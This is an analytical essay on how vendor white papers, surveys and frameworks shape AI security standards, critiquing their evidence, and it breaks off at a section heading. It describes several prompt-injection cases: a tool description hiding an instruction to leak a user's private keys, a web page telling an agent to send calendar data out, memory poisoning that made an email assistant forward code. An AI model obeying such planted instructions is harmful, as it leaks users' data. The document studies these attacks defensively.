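# How vendor and consultancy publications shape AI security norms and standards

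## What grey literature is and who writes it in AI security

Librarians use the term "grey literature" for reports, white papers, blog posts and frameworks that organisations issue themselves, outside commercial and academic publishing. In AI security, which means protecting AI systems against attack and misuse, much of the practical guidance first appears in this form. Many of the writers work for companies that sell security products, audits or advice. Some of what they write later appears in government guidelines, purchasing contracts and audits, and the term "tool poisoning" went most of the way there in under a year.

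Invariant Labs builds security software for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools as well as producing text. On 1 April 2025 it published *MCP Security Notification* (2025), a warning about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. The model receives each tool's full written description, but the user usually sees a shortened version. Invariant's researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers and hid in its description an instruction to read the user's private keys and pass them along as a "sidenote". When they tested it on Cursor, a coding agent, the agent followed the instruction. In a second experiment, a malicious tool's description made the agent redirect emails that it sent through a different, trusted tool. The researchers called these "Tool Poisoning Attacks" and recommended several remedies, including their own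 product.

Eight days later, the programmer Simon Willison explained the term on his blog. "Tool Poisoning" then became the third entry in OWASP's top ten MCP risks. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. It labels the list a beta, still in pilot testing, but companies have already built on it. Microsoft's *MCP03* matches the entry to the company's Azure cloud products. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / MCP Top 10* turns the list into 10 risks and 30 controls (specific safeguards, such as a limit on what an agent may access). Practical DevSecOps, a training company, tells its readers that the categories are "stable enough to cite".

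In March 2026 the idea reached NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had asked for public comments on agent security. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that writes standards for digital identity, submitted *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), which has an entry on "tool description poisoning" and credits Invariant Labs with demonstrating such attacks. The response mentions OWASP only for its general list on generative AI, so Invariant Labs' claim reached NIST independently of the OWASP entry.

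A buyer's questionnaire, the form in which a customer asks suppliers about their security, would come next. The evidence for this step is mostly prediction. Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a vendor's guide to the list, warns as part of a sales pitch that teams without an inventory of their AI components face "uncomfortable questions in the next audit cycle". Still, a question like "How do you detect changes to a tool's description after approval?" would be easy to write, and the person answering it would probably never have heard of the two experiments on Cursor.

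### Agents, prompt injection and guardrails

Tool poisoning is a kind of prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes the model act against the intentions of its developer or user. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comment to NIST from the AI search company Perplexity, gives an example. A user sends a browsing agent to a web page where someone has planted an instruction to read the user's Google Calendar and send the entries to an outside server. The agent may comply because language models cannot reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only process. Security people call this variant indirect because the attacker leaves text where the agent will find it instead of writing to the agent. Anthropic (2026), in its own comment to NIST, explains that manipulating an agent is more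 serious than manipulating a chatbot because the agent acts in the world instead of only giving a bad answer.

A guardrail is a check around the model meant to prevent this. In the calendar case, a filter could scan the page before the model receives it. A sandbox (a closed-off environment) could keep the calendar out of the agent's reach. Or a fixed rule in ordinary code could block any transfer of calendar data to an unknown address, whatever the model decides. Li and colleagues treat such defences as layers, and Perplexity wants at least one layer outside the model. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest of the comments to NIST, find the same advice from the security vendors CrowdStrike and Elastic. It may well be good advice. Two policy groups cited attacks that adapt to the defence and get past it more than 90% of the time. But these vendors also sell security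 layers, and readers of a vendor's recommendation usually have to consider both its merits and the vendor's commercial interest.

### What makes a document grey

Librarians have argued for decades over how to define grey literature. A 1997 conference in Luxembourg defined it as material from government, academia, business and industry that commercial publishers do not control. A 2004 conference in New York added that publishing must not be the producer's main activity. The Prague definition of 2010 drew on a literature review and a survey of 108 people, most of them information specialists. *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* (Schöpfel, 2011) kept the earlier wording and added that intellectual property rights must protect the documents, which must also be "of sufficient quality to be collected and preserved" by libraries or institutional repositories.

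The quality condition is the most problematic part of the definition. In the survey, 81% of respondents rated the way a document circulates as important to the definition, but only 56% rated quality as important. Schöpfel cites Erwin, who found in 2006 that researchers still distrusted grey literature, and Wessels, who argued in 1997 that a prestigious organisation's name can guarantee a document's quality. Wessels's argument is weaker in AI security, because the prestigious name on the cover often belongs to a company with something to sell. Mackenzie Owen's position, also from 1997, is more useful here because it takes "grey" to describe how a document is distributed and to imply nothing about its merit. On that view, a NIST guideline and a start-up's blog post are both grey literature, and a reader has to judge their quality on other grounds.

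### From threat report to law

People in the field use "framework", "standard" and "guideline" loosely, often for the same document. The differences matter most when an organisation decides not to follow one of these documents.

| Document | Who issues it | What happens to an organisation that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat report: an account of attacks that someone found or staged | Vendors, researchers, government agencies | Nothing formal, though it may miss a real attack |
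| Taxonomy: a scheme of names for attacks or risks | MITRE, NIST, vendors | Nothing, beyond confusion when it talks to others |
| Framework: a scheme of risks or controls that organisations are invited to follow | NIST, OWASP, vendors, consultancies | Nothing at first; later, perhaps, questions from buyers |
| Control catalogue: a list of safeguards to put in place | NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, vendors | It fails any assessment that uses the catalogue |
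| Standard: a specification from a recognised body | ISO, the European committees | It cannot get the certificate; no penalty unless a contract or law requires the standard |
| Contract term | The buyer | It loses the sale, or breaches the contract |
| Law | Legislatures and regulators | Fines, orders or lawsuits |

A document can move down this table without anyone running a new test. For example, LatticeFlow AI turned OWASP's ranked list of risks into a catalogue of 30 controls. Vendors themselves distinguish between naming attacks and prescribing safeguards. While presenting Cisco's own framework, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) faults ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, for prescribing no controls, which means organisations must combine it with something else.

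Norms are not in the table because nobody issues them. A norm is what practitioners, buyers and courts come to expect, whether or not anyone has written it into a standard. NIST (2026) said that the comments on agent security would inform voluntary guidelines. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that the guidelines will be voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and buyers and insurers to copy it into their own conditions. This is an economist's expectation about guidance that did not yet exist, but it explains why so many companies comment.

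### The bodies and their overlapping membership

NIST issues guidelines that US federal agencies and many companies follow. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI since autumn 2026) handles AI agents and put out NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes voluntary standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation manages its AI systems. The European standards committees, CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

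Businesses also write grey literature. Vendors sell security products or AI systems. Analysts such as Gartner and Forrester sell research and advice to the companies that buy from vendors. Auditors such as PwC sell assurance, meaning audits, certifications and assessments offered as proof that an organisation meets a standard.

Many of the same employers are represented among the people who write industry publications and the people who write standards. The founding members of an OWASP project to score the severity of agent risks include people from Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Anthropic, PwC and Gartner, as well as NIST and the US government's cybersecurity agency. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, has authors at the security vendor Snyk, at Microsoft and at an OWASP project, and one who lists both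 Huawei and ISO's AI committee as affiliations. Most of the people who understand these attacks work at such places, and a committee without them would write worse documents. But when an OWASP list, a vendor's framework and a comment to NIST all name the same risk, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears, because the same small group of people may have written all three.

Researchers outside the companies then cite the results. *MATRA* (2026), a study of how to map possible attacks on an agent, cites OWASP, MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and Cisco's framework. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the comments that OpenAI and Perplexity sent to NIST. Such a citation may only credit an idea, but a later reader can easily mistake the idea for a finding.

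### Three questions of validation

Validation means testing whether a framework does what its users rely on it to do. This involves checking whether the framework covers the real risks, whether two assessors who apply it to the same system reach the same result, and whether organisations that follow it suffer less harm.

Coverage is the easiest to study, but even coverage figures need careful interpretation. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems of several cooperating agents. OWASP's work on agents ranked first, with 65.3% coverage. A generative AI model produced about 1,700 candidates for the threat list, and a professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI did the initial review. A framework could therefore lose marks for omitting a threat that has never occurred and never will.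 The 65.3% figure is also hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that no framework covers the majority of any single category. The scoring scale may explain this. If marks ran from one to three and the percentage is the average mark divided by three, 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, just below the 2 that the authors expected as a minimum. On that scale, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still score 33%.

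Agreement between assessors depends on how terms are defined, and the definition of tool poisoning has drifted quickly. Invariant Labs used the term for malicious instructions inside a tool's description. OWASP's entry also covers compromised tools, plugins and their outputs, and the same top ten has separate entries for supply-chain tampering and prompt injection. If the owner of a harmless tool adds a hidden instruction after the customer has approved it, one assessor could classify that as poisoning and another as tampering. An assessor who checks only descriptions could also pass a system that would fail if its outputs were checked.

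Whether a framework reduces harm is the question that matters most to the people it is meant to protect, and the hardest to answer. Answering it requires counting incidents among organisations that follow the framework and comparing them with similar organisations that do not. In March 2026 there were few incidents to count. Anthropic wrote that the threats it listed came from its own research and from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, rather than from observed incidents, and that most attackers still made more money from phishing and ransomware. There is also no settled view of which events to count. The company describes an agent that is supposed to delete emails meeting two conditions but deletes every email meeting either one. Nobody attacked the agent and it stayed within its permissions, so the case fits poorly with NIST's definition of an incident, which depends on a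 lack of lawful authority. Li and colleagues point to the opposite case, a recorded attack on an agent platform called OpenClaw in which the language model played no part.

A control can do well on coverage and assessor agreement without reducing attacks. Suppose a framework contains this rule: "A named employee must approve every tool before an agent may use it." The rule does well on coverage because malicious tools are a real risk. Two assessors would also agree on whether a company complies, since they only need to check for a signature next to each tool. Now suppose that 100 companies adopt the rule and pass their audits, 100 similar companies do not adopt it, and after a year each group has had six credential thefts through poisoned tools. The rule has made no visible difference, because either the employee approved a shortened description that left out the hidden instruction, or the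 tool's owner changed the description a week later. Invariant Labs described both weaknesses in 2025.

### Evidence in grey and peer-reviewed work

Invariant's post is grey literature by any definition, and its central claim is well supported. Invariant published the text of its malicious tools and named the agent it attacked, so a sceptical reader could repeat the experiment in an afternoon. The company also recommends its own product in the post, but gives no evidence that the product reduces the danger, since both experiments show only that the attacks work.

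Some grey literature also goes through serious review. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda by authors from the think tank RAND, the AI security company Irregular and others. Irregular sells red-teaming and audits, and the agenda recommends more of both. The agenda opens with an unusually frank disclosure that adopting it could expand Irregular's market. RAND gave this disclosure to reviewers with no financial stake and asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors with a conflict of interest. This is a sensible check for bias, but it doesn't show whether the recommended audits would prevent any attacks.

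Journal peer review has the same limit. Referees judge whether a method is sound and whether the conclusions follow from the data. They seldom rerun the experiments, and they cannot supply a comparison of incident rates that the paper lacks. Even if a refereed paper shows that its taxonomy is thorough, a company still does not know whether adopting the taxonomy will lead to fewer attacks.

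## How companies produce AI security frameworks and why they publish before testing

Companies that write AI security frameworks often start with a problem their own staff have encountered. They name the problem, group it with others in a taxonomy, recommend controls, map the result to frameworks that buyers already know, and publish. Cisco, which makes networking equipment and sells a security product called AI Defense, took all these steps in producing its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework of December 2025. Readers can check its publications to see what testing it reported at each step.

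### Cisco's framework, step by step

Cisco had a product before it had this framework. Its earlier list of threats, the *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, appears under the AI Defense heading on the company's website. The list includes "Code Detection" as a threat but describes it as a filter that keeps software code out of a model's inputs and outputs. One entry for prompt injection also begins with the aim of preventing it. Cisco does not explain how it wrote the list, but these entries look like product features relabeled as threats.

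Starting from a product is reasonable, since people who build filters see a lot of attacks. Cisco takes some of its examples from attacks it observed in the wild and others from its own research and red-teaming. These examples are the best evidence in the process, but like Invariant Labs' experiments, they show only that the attacks work.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* groups attacks by what the attacker wants. It lists 19 objectives, such as goal hijacking, with 40 techniques for achieving them and 112 variants of those techniques. It also explains how the company's researchers compiled a separate list of 25 kinds of harmful content. They reviewed research, datasets, published standards and existing guardrail products, then merged the categories they found, weighing how severe each harm is and how feasible it is to detect. The detection criterion suits a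 company that sells filters, because a harm that no filter can catch is less likely to get a category. For the 19 objectives, the report gives design principles, such as covering the whole life of an AI system, but does not state how many incidents the researchers reviewed or how they decided that two attacks belong together.

Some of the objectives are partly predictions. Cisco explains in *The New Baseline for AI Security*, the post that launched the framework, that they cover both attacks people have observed and attacks that are feasible but unseen outside research. The list in the report's appendix does not mark which are which. Cisco treats this breadth as an advantage, and criticises MITRE's ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios. A catalogue of documented attacks always lags somewhat behind new ones, but readers can check its entries against events,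 which they can't do for attacks that haven't happened.

Cisco reports no test of whether two people would classify the same attack the same way. Several labels also differ between the main text and the appendix of its report. Objective 2 is data theft in the main text but jailbreaking in the appendix, and objective 5 is system manipulation in the main text but persistence (an attacker's ability to stay in a system) in the appendix. Technique 1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in one place and "Goal Manipulation" in the other. These mismatches are probably left over from an earlier draft, and easy to fix. But Cisco recommends the scheme for sharing information about incidents, and a company using the main text would file the same incident under a different number from a company using the appendix.

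The closest thing to an evaluation of Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* is a table comparing it with MITRE's ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, OWASP's lists and the guidelines of AI companies. The table has seven rows, including content safety, supply chain and "unified integration". Cisco gave its own framework a "Yes" in all seven, and gave the other four columns three in total, out of a possible 28. Cisco also chose the rows, most of which restate its own design principles, so a high score was almost guaranteed. On its web page for the framework, Cisco writes that it helped develop the NIST, MITRE and OWASP documents, so it was giving low scores to work it had contributed to.

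Cisco left most of the controls in its AI security framework for later. Its lists of MCP and supply-chain threats include suggested mitigations, but the researchers write that the first release does not comprehensively match objectives to controls. They describe standard test suites for verifying that defences work as part of a vision for the future. Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) reports that Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI security research, said at the launch that her team was still building its catalogue of mitigations. Holding back untested controls is arguably the careful choice, but it meant that in December 2025 buyers could learn much more from the framework about threats than about how to address them.

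Cisco used judgement to match its framework to existing documents, and it reports no testing of the matches. The report connects Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, on accuracy and cybersecurity, to "System Manipulation (OB-005)", but its appendix uses that number for persistence. The crosswalk in the earlier taxonomy matches hate speech, profanity and environmental harm to OWASP's entry on prompt injection, although a model can produce all of these without prompt injection. OWASP's list had no better entry, and leaving the cells empty would have made the crosswalk look unfinished.

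Cisco gave news of the framework to Axios first. It built the framework into AI Defense and two free tools, MCP Scanner and A2A Scanner, which look for threats in agents' connections to tools and to other agents. By September 2026, AI Defense mapped every simulated attack in its red-teaming to the framework, according to Cisco's product overview. Cisco calls the framework "vendor-agnostic", and anyone may use it. But AI Defense customers get test results sorted into Cisco's categories, and will find them harder to compare with results from a rival that sorts attacks differently.

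### Four other frameworks

Cisco's process was fairly typical. Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023, and *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced an industry forum to build on it. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog, introduced MAESTRO, a method for working out how someone might attack a system of agents. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) lists 27 ways agents can fail. Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* describes the company's framework, AI TRiSM (trust, risk and security management), as a set of technologies that help a company enforce its AI policies.

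| Framework | Source of its categories | Testing reported | Link to products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's framework | Reviews of existing material, Cisco's own research and red-teaming | A coverage table that Cisco filled in | AI Defense and two free scanners |
| SAIF | Google's own experience and best practices | None cited when Google donated it | A guide to applying it in Google Cloud |
| MAESTRO | One author's comparison of six older methods, plus his own model of an agent system | None at launch | None at launch, though his firm sells training and consulting |
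| Microsoft's taxonomy | Red-teaming, review by Microsoft teams, outside interviews | One attack demonstration, then a year of red-teaming | None named |
| AI TRiSM | Gartner's analysts | None cited | Vendors sell products that match it |

Google later donated part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) to an industry body. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced that the coalition would maintain and expand Google's risk map. The coalition has more than 40 industry partners, and its sponsors include Microsoft, IBM and several security vendors. J.R. Rao of IBM, who co-chairs its technical committee, welcomed the arrival of "proven security frameworks" but cited no test. The donation brought in more reviewers, who may catch mistakes that Google's staff would miss. It also gave a company's document the status of an industry body's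 publication. OWASP has accepted a similar donation, the Agent Control Standard. Google still benefits commercially, as SAIF matches 15 risks to controls and Google (2025) published a technical guide to implementing them, which Google Cloud promotes to its customers.

MAESTRO spread fastest relative to the evidence behind it. Ken Huang, who created it, runs a training and consulting firm and co-chairs the Alliance's working groups on AI safety. He compared six established threat modelling methods on paper, found that all neglected agents, and proposed dividing an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the marketplace where agents meet users. He then listed threats for each layer. He reported no trial of the method, though he invited readers to use it and share their findings. A trial might have shown that two careful analysts could put the same attack in different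 layers, because Huang lists training data poisoning under both the model and data layers, and model theft under three layers.

The post appeared on 6 February 2025. By April, OWASP had a guide to threat modelling that used MAESTRO, according to *Reference for Repeatable Agentic AI Threat Modeling*, a playbook based on that guide. Huang was also a core contributor to OWASP's list of risks for language models, which may have helped. In August, *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied the method to an agent that monitors networks. Academic use is a good sign, but one application cannot show whether MAESTRO finds more threats than the methods it was meant to replace. Testing that would require giving the same system to two groups of analysts, one with MAESTRO and one with an older method, and comparing what each group missed.

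Microsoft did the most testing of the five. Its researchers built an email assistant with a memory and sent it a message containing a hidden instruction for it to remember. Later, when the assistant handled emails about internal code, it forwarded them to an outsider in four cases out of ten. After the researchers told the assistant to check its memory before replying, the rate rose above 80%. The experiment used only ten relevant emails, but the researchers describe the set-up in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. They recommended two defences, outside approval for new memories and a check on whether a memory makes sense in context, but did not report trying either one. A few more runs with the defences switched on would have provided a first test of them.

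Microsoft also checked its predictions after publishing them. In April 2025, Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) described the effort to ground the taxonomy in "concrete and realistic failures". *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) called the same version "largely forward-looking". After a year of attacking deployed agents, the company's red team found that some predictions had held and others had failed, and it added seven categories. The weakness its testers exploited most consistently was human approval, partly because people tire of approval requests and start clicking yes, a problem the first version had warned about. The announcement doesn't include attack counts or list the failed predictions, so outsiders cannot work out how accurate the original was. Still, Microsoft's is the only one of the five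 frameworks whose publisher has reported that part of it was wrong.

### Why companies don't wait

Gartner's work on "guardian agents", AI systems that supervise other AI systems, shows what a company can gain by naming something early. In June 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that guardian agents would take 10–15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. It published its first guide to the guardian agent market eight months later, on 25 February 2026. Daily Security Review's *Gartner Publishes Its First Market Guide for Guardian Agents* explains that such a guide defines a market and doesn't rank its vendors. The next day Mogilevsky (2026), in *Astrix Named in the Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, announced that the guide listed his employer, Astrix. A listing is valuable to a young vendor even without a ranking, because buyers who have been told to get a guardian agent need a list of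 companies to call.

AI TRiSM works in a similar way. An extract in Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* defines TRiSM as a market with four layers of technology, two of them new to AI. Gartner's advice on governing AI includes implementing "AI TRiSM technology", so accepting the framework means accepting that there is something to buy. Vendors then design products to fit the definition. The founder of EnforceAuth, a company that controls what AI systems may access, told CIO Influence that his firm designed its product "to map exactly to what Gartner's research says enterprises need". This is efficient if Gartner's analysts are right about what enterprises need, but if they are wrong, many vendors will make the same mistake.

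Frameworks also bring in sales leads, the contact details of potential buyers. IBM's web page *Gartner® Market Guide for AI TRiSM* offers Gartner's guide next to a description of two IBM products and a form for business contact details. In the small print, Gartner says its research consists of opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact". A security manager who fills in the form to learn about AI risk has told IBM that her company is worried about that risk and has a budget. IBM gets this lead if the guide looks useful when she finds it, whether or not its advice later reduces attacks.

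The third incentive is to be first to publish. Cisco called its earlier list the first taxonomy to combine security and safety risks, and its new framework "one of the first holistic attempts" to cover the full range. Testing before publication would put such claims at risk. A comparison of incident rates might take a year or more, require customers who admit to breaches, and find that a control does nothing. Even a good result would give the vendor only a limited advantage, because rivals could immediately recommend the same control without paying for the study.

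### Lemons and silver bullets

These incentives would matter less if buyers could judge quality for themselves. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain what happens when they cannot. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer the price of an average car, and owners of good cars refuse to sell for that amount.

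The same thing can happen with filters against prompt injection. Suppose half the filters on sale are good. A good one saves the buyer $100,000 a year in losses and costs the vendor $70,000 to provide. A poor one saves $20,000 and costs $10,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. At that price, vendors of good filters lose $10,000 on every sale, so they leave the market or lower their quality. Buyers eventually realise that only poor filters remain and offer at most $20,000. Good filters are no longer sold, even though a buyer and a vendor who both knew a filter was good could have agreed on $85,000 and each gained $15,000.

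A good vendor can distinguish itself from a poor one with a signal that is too hard for the poor one to copy. Surviving a year of attacks by independent testers would be such a signal. A framework is a weak signal, because a vendor with a poor filter can write just as long a taxonomy, and fill in a coverage table just as generously, as a vendor with a good one.

Ian Grigg, who works on financial cryptography, argued in *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008) that the security market has a worse information problem than Akerlof's used-car market, where the seller at least knows whether the car runs. A seller of security often doesn't know whether the product works, because attackers adapt and a customer who suffers no breach may have been lucky. Grigg called the goods in such a market silver bullets. Because neither side can measure quality, buyers copy one another and settle on "best practices".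 These may not prevent a breach, but they protect the person who chose them from blame afterwards. In the example above, the maker of the $100,000 filter would not know that it had the better product, and buyers would choose between the two by whatever they could see, such as a place in an analyst's guide or a column of "Yes" marks.

Akerlof's and Grigg's accounts lead to different remedies. If vendors know how well their products work, as in Akerlof's account, buyers can demand the results. If vendors don't know, as in Grigg's, someone has to run the tests first. Grigg's account fits the frameworks better. Cisco was still planning its test suites when it published, and Microsoft needed a year to discover which of its predictions were wrong. Akerlof's account may fit the products better. A company that sells a prompt-injection filter can run thousands of known attacks against it in an afternoon,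 and probably has. It knows more about the filter's failures than its customers do, though it still doesn't know how well the filter will work against an attacker who has studied it.

### The case for publishing early

Vendors can answer some of this criticism by pointing out that they often see attacks before anyone else and find serious flaws. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sold protection for AI systems, disclosed a vulnerability called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot might later pass confidential data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, so the disclosure made Copilot's users safer as well as bringing Aim publicity. A journal might have taken a year to publish the finding,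 leaving defenders at other companies without a warning in the meantime.

Researchers have to agree on a term such as "memory poisoning" before they can count cases of it, so requiring proof that every taxonomy is useful before publication would leave them with nothing to count. The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy gave its red team a list of failures to look for, and Microsoft improved the list after the team had spent a year looking for them. Microsoft also advises readers to use the taxonomy to think about threats and not as "a compliance checklist".

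This defence is strong for warnings and names. It is weaker for controls, because a control costs money and takes up attention every day that a company uses it, and can take the place of something better. An employee who approves 200 agent actions a day has less time to look closely at the one that matters. A vendor could publish an attack immediately, as Invariant Labs did with tool poisoning, and mark each recommended control as tested or untested. The labels would add a few words per control without delaying publication, but a vendor would find it awkward to print "untested" next to a product already on sale.

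### AI-written research notes

Writing a framework used to take a team several months, which limited how many were published. AI is weakening that limit. The Cloud Security Alliance now issues research notes that it labels as AI-assisted and not officially reviewed, which is more disclosure than many publishers offer. AI speeds up writing more than it speeds up expert review. Suppose a group writes two notes a month and an expert takes a day to check each. If AI lets the group write 40, checking them would take 40 working days a month, more than one person can do. The group would have to hire another expert, publish less than it could, or skip the review.

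Publishing more frameworks also creates demand for crosswalks, which are documents that map one framework to another. Five frameworks allow ten crosswalks between pairs, and 20 allow 190. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems*, from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reviews frameworks from NIST, MITRE, OWASP and others, identifies gaps in them, and lists better mapping between frameworks among the things still missing. It advises organisations that they will probably need several frameworks. One of its suggested starting points is a scheme from Amazon, a founding sponsor of the coalition. A language model can draft a crosswalk in minutes because the task requires comparing descriptions, without testing any attack or defence.

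The greater danger is that these documents can make one report look like several by citing each other. Suppose a vendor reports one case of an attack. An AI-assisted note summarises the report, a second vendor cites the note, and a later note cites both vendors. A reader who finds all four documents may conclude that the attack is common. An AI system searching the web for sources could make the same mistake and repeat it in a new document.

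Warnings and details about authorship can also get lost when other publications cite a framework. The post that introduced MAESTRO names one author, Huang, but *MAESTRO threat modeling*, by the security vendor Snyk, credits the method to the Cloud Security Alliance "in collaboration with leading AI security researchers". The newsletter Resilient Cyber was more open in *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely*. Its writer joked about "yet another framework" but recommended it, and disclosed that he had contributed to books by Huang, who is a friend. After many citations, the warning "not officially reviewed" is likely to be lost too.

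## How vendor surveys and threat reports become accepted facts

Statistics lose their caveats at least as easily as frameworks do. A company surveys its customers or a panel of managers and puts the most striking percentage in a press release. News sites repeat it, a policy paper cites one of the news stories, and later writers cite the policy paper. Their readers see a percentage and a citation, but not who answered the survey or what the question was.

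A finding from IBM's yearly study of data breaches changed when a later publication repeated it. In 2025 IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 600 organisations. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reported that 13% of them, or about 78, had suffered AI-related breaches, and that nearly all of these lacked "proper access controls". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the finding but says that 97% of the organisations with AI-related breaches "had no access controls on their AI systems". This version describes organisations with poor controls as having none, and it omits that the 97% refers to about 76 organisations.

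The policy paper *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) changes another IBM figure when it reports, under the heading "Empirical Evidence", that AI-driven cyberattacks rose 56% in a year. IBM (2026) had announced that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled, a 56% increase. That appears to be a rise in the AI-enabled share of breaches in IBM's sample, from about 16% to 25%, rather than a rise in the number of attacks. If AI-enabled breaches fell from 160 out of 1,000 one year to 150 out of 600 the next, their share would still rise by 56%.

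### HiddenLayer's 77%

HiddenLayer (2024), which sells security software for AI models, announced on 6 March 2024 that 77% of companies had "identified breaches to their AI in the past year". It had surveyed 150 IT security and data science leaders, so about 115 people had reported a breach. In the press release, HiddenLayer did not explain how it chose the respondents, whether any were its customers, or how many other people declined to answer. It also did not give the question's wording or define a breach.

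In its next survey, a year later, HiddenLayer reported that 74% of 250 IT leaders "definitely" knew of an AI breach at their organisation, up from 67% the year before. HiddenLayer's original figure for that earlier year was 77%, so it probably included about 15 people who gave a less certain answer, such as "probably". HiddenLayer's headline was that AI breaches were on the rise, but its two headline figures fell slightly, from 77% to 74%.

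The 2026 survey makes the trend even harder to read. HiddenLayer (2026) reported that 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach, which the press release rounds up to "over a third". At most 69% could therefore have known of a breach, a smaller share than in 2025. The release gives no overall breach rate. It puts the sample at 250 people, but the company's web page for the report, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), advertises research from more than 500.

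The missing definition matters because people use "AI breach" for very different events. In interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, participants most often mentioned incidents in which staff uploaded their organisation's material to public AI tools, usually with good intentions. Two managers at the same company could honestly give opposite answers to a question about AI breaches if one was thinking of such an upload and the other of someone stealing or manipulating a model.

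Asking survey respondents to describe the incidents they report can change the result substantially. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems, and published the full questionnaire. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, but when asked what had happened, only five (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning. Two of those five doubted that anyone had caused the failure on purpose. Others described data breaches or hackers using their computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify. The survey also included an attack that the researchers had made up, and some participants rated it as highly relevant.

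If HiddenLayer's respondents had been like these practitioners, about 24 of the 115 would have described an attack on a model, or 16% of the sample instead of 77%. This is only an illustration, since the surveys reached different people and chatbots spread through companies between the two. But other vendors' surveys also produced much lower figures. HackerOne's *1/3 of Companies Experienced an AI Security Incident* (May 2024) put the share with an AI-related incident at a third, although "incident" is usually a broader term than "breach". IBM's figure is lower still, at 13%, even though IBM surveys only organisations that have already had a breach of some kind.

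News sites repeated the 77% figure on the day of the announcement. BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024) gave the sample size in its first sentence. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, gave the sample size as 50. Tech.co's *Study* (2024) described the survey as a study of "businesses". HiddenLayer loosened its own claim on the download page for its *AI Threat landscape Report 2024* (2024), writing that 77% of companies "have already faced AI breaches" without mentioning the past year.

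Two years later the figure appeared in *The AI security questionnaire, sentence-by-sentence for 2026* (Braidwood, 2026), which offers more than 80 questions that companies can put to their AI suppliers. Braidwood runs GLACIS, which sells help with answering them. To explain why buyers need the questions, he writes that 77% of organisations identified AI-related breaches "in the past year" and credits HiddenLayer's 2024 report, but the year that report covered had ended more than two years earlier. Many of the questions, including one about defences against prompt injection, are sensible and don't depend on the 77% figure.

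A finding about the causes of breaches also changed when another vendor repeated it. In HiddenLayer's second survey, 33% of respondents who named a source of AI breaches pointed to chatbots. The *2025 AI Risk Report* from the security vendor Anvilogic restated this as 33% of reported breaches being "linked to chatbot manipulation". But respondents could evidently name more than one source, and a breach can involve a chatbot without anyone manipulating it.

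A vendor's survey can also gain authority from the site that hosts it. In May 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance republished Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) with a headline that 92% of security professionals were concerned about AI agents. The Alliance clearly labels it as Darktrace's work, but a hurried writer may credit the figure to the Alliance.

### The 80% ransomware paper

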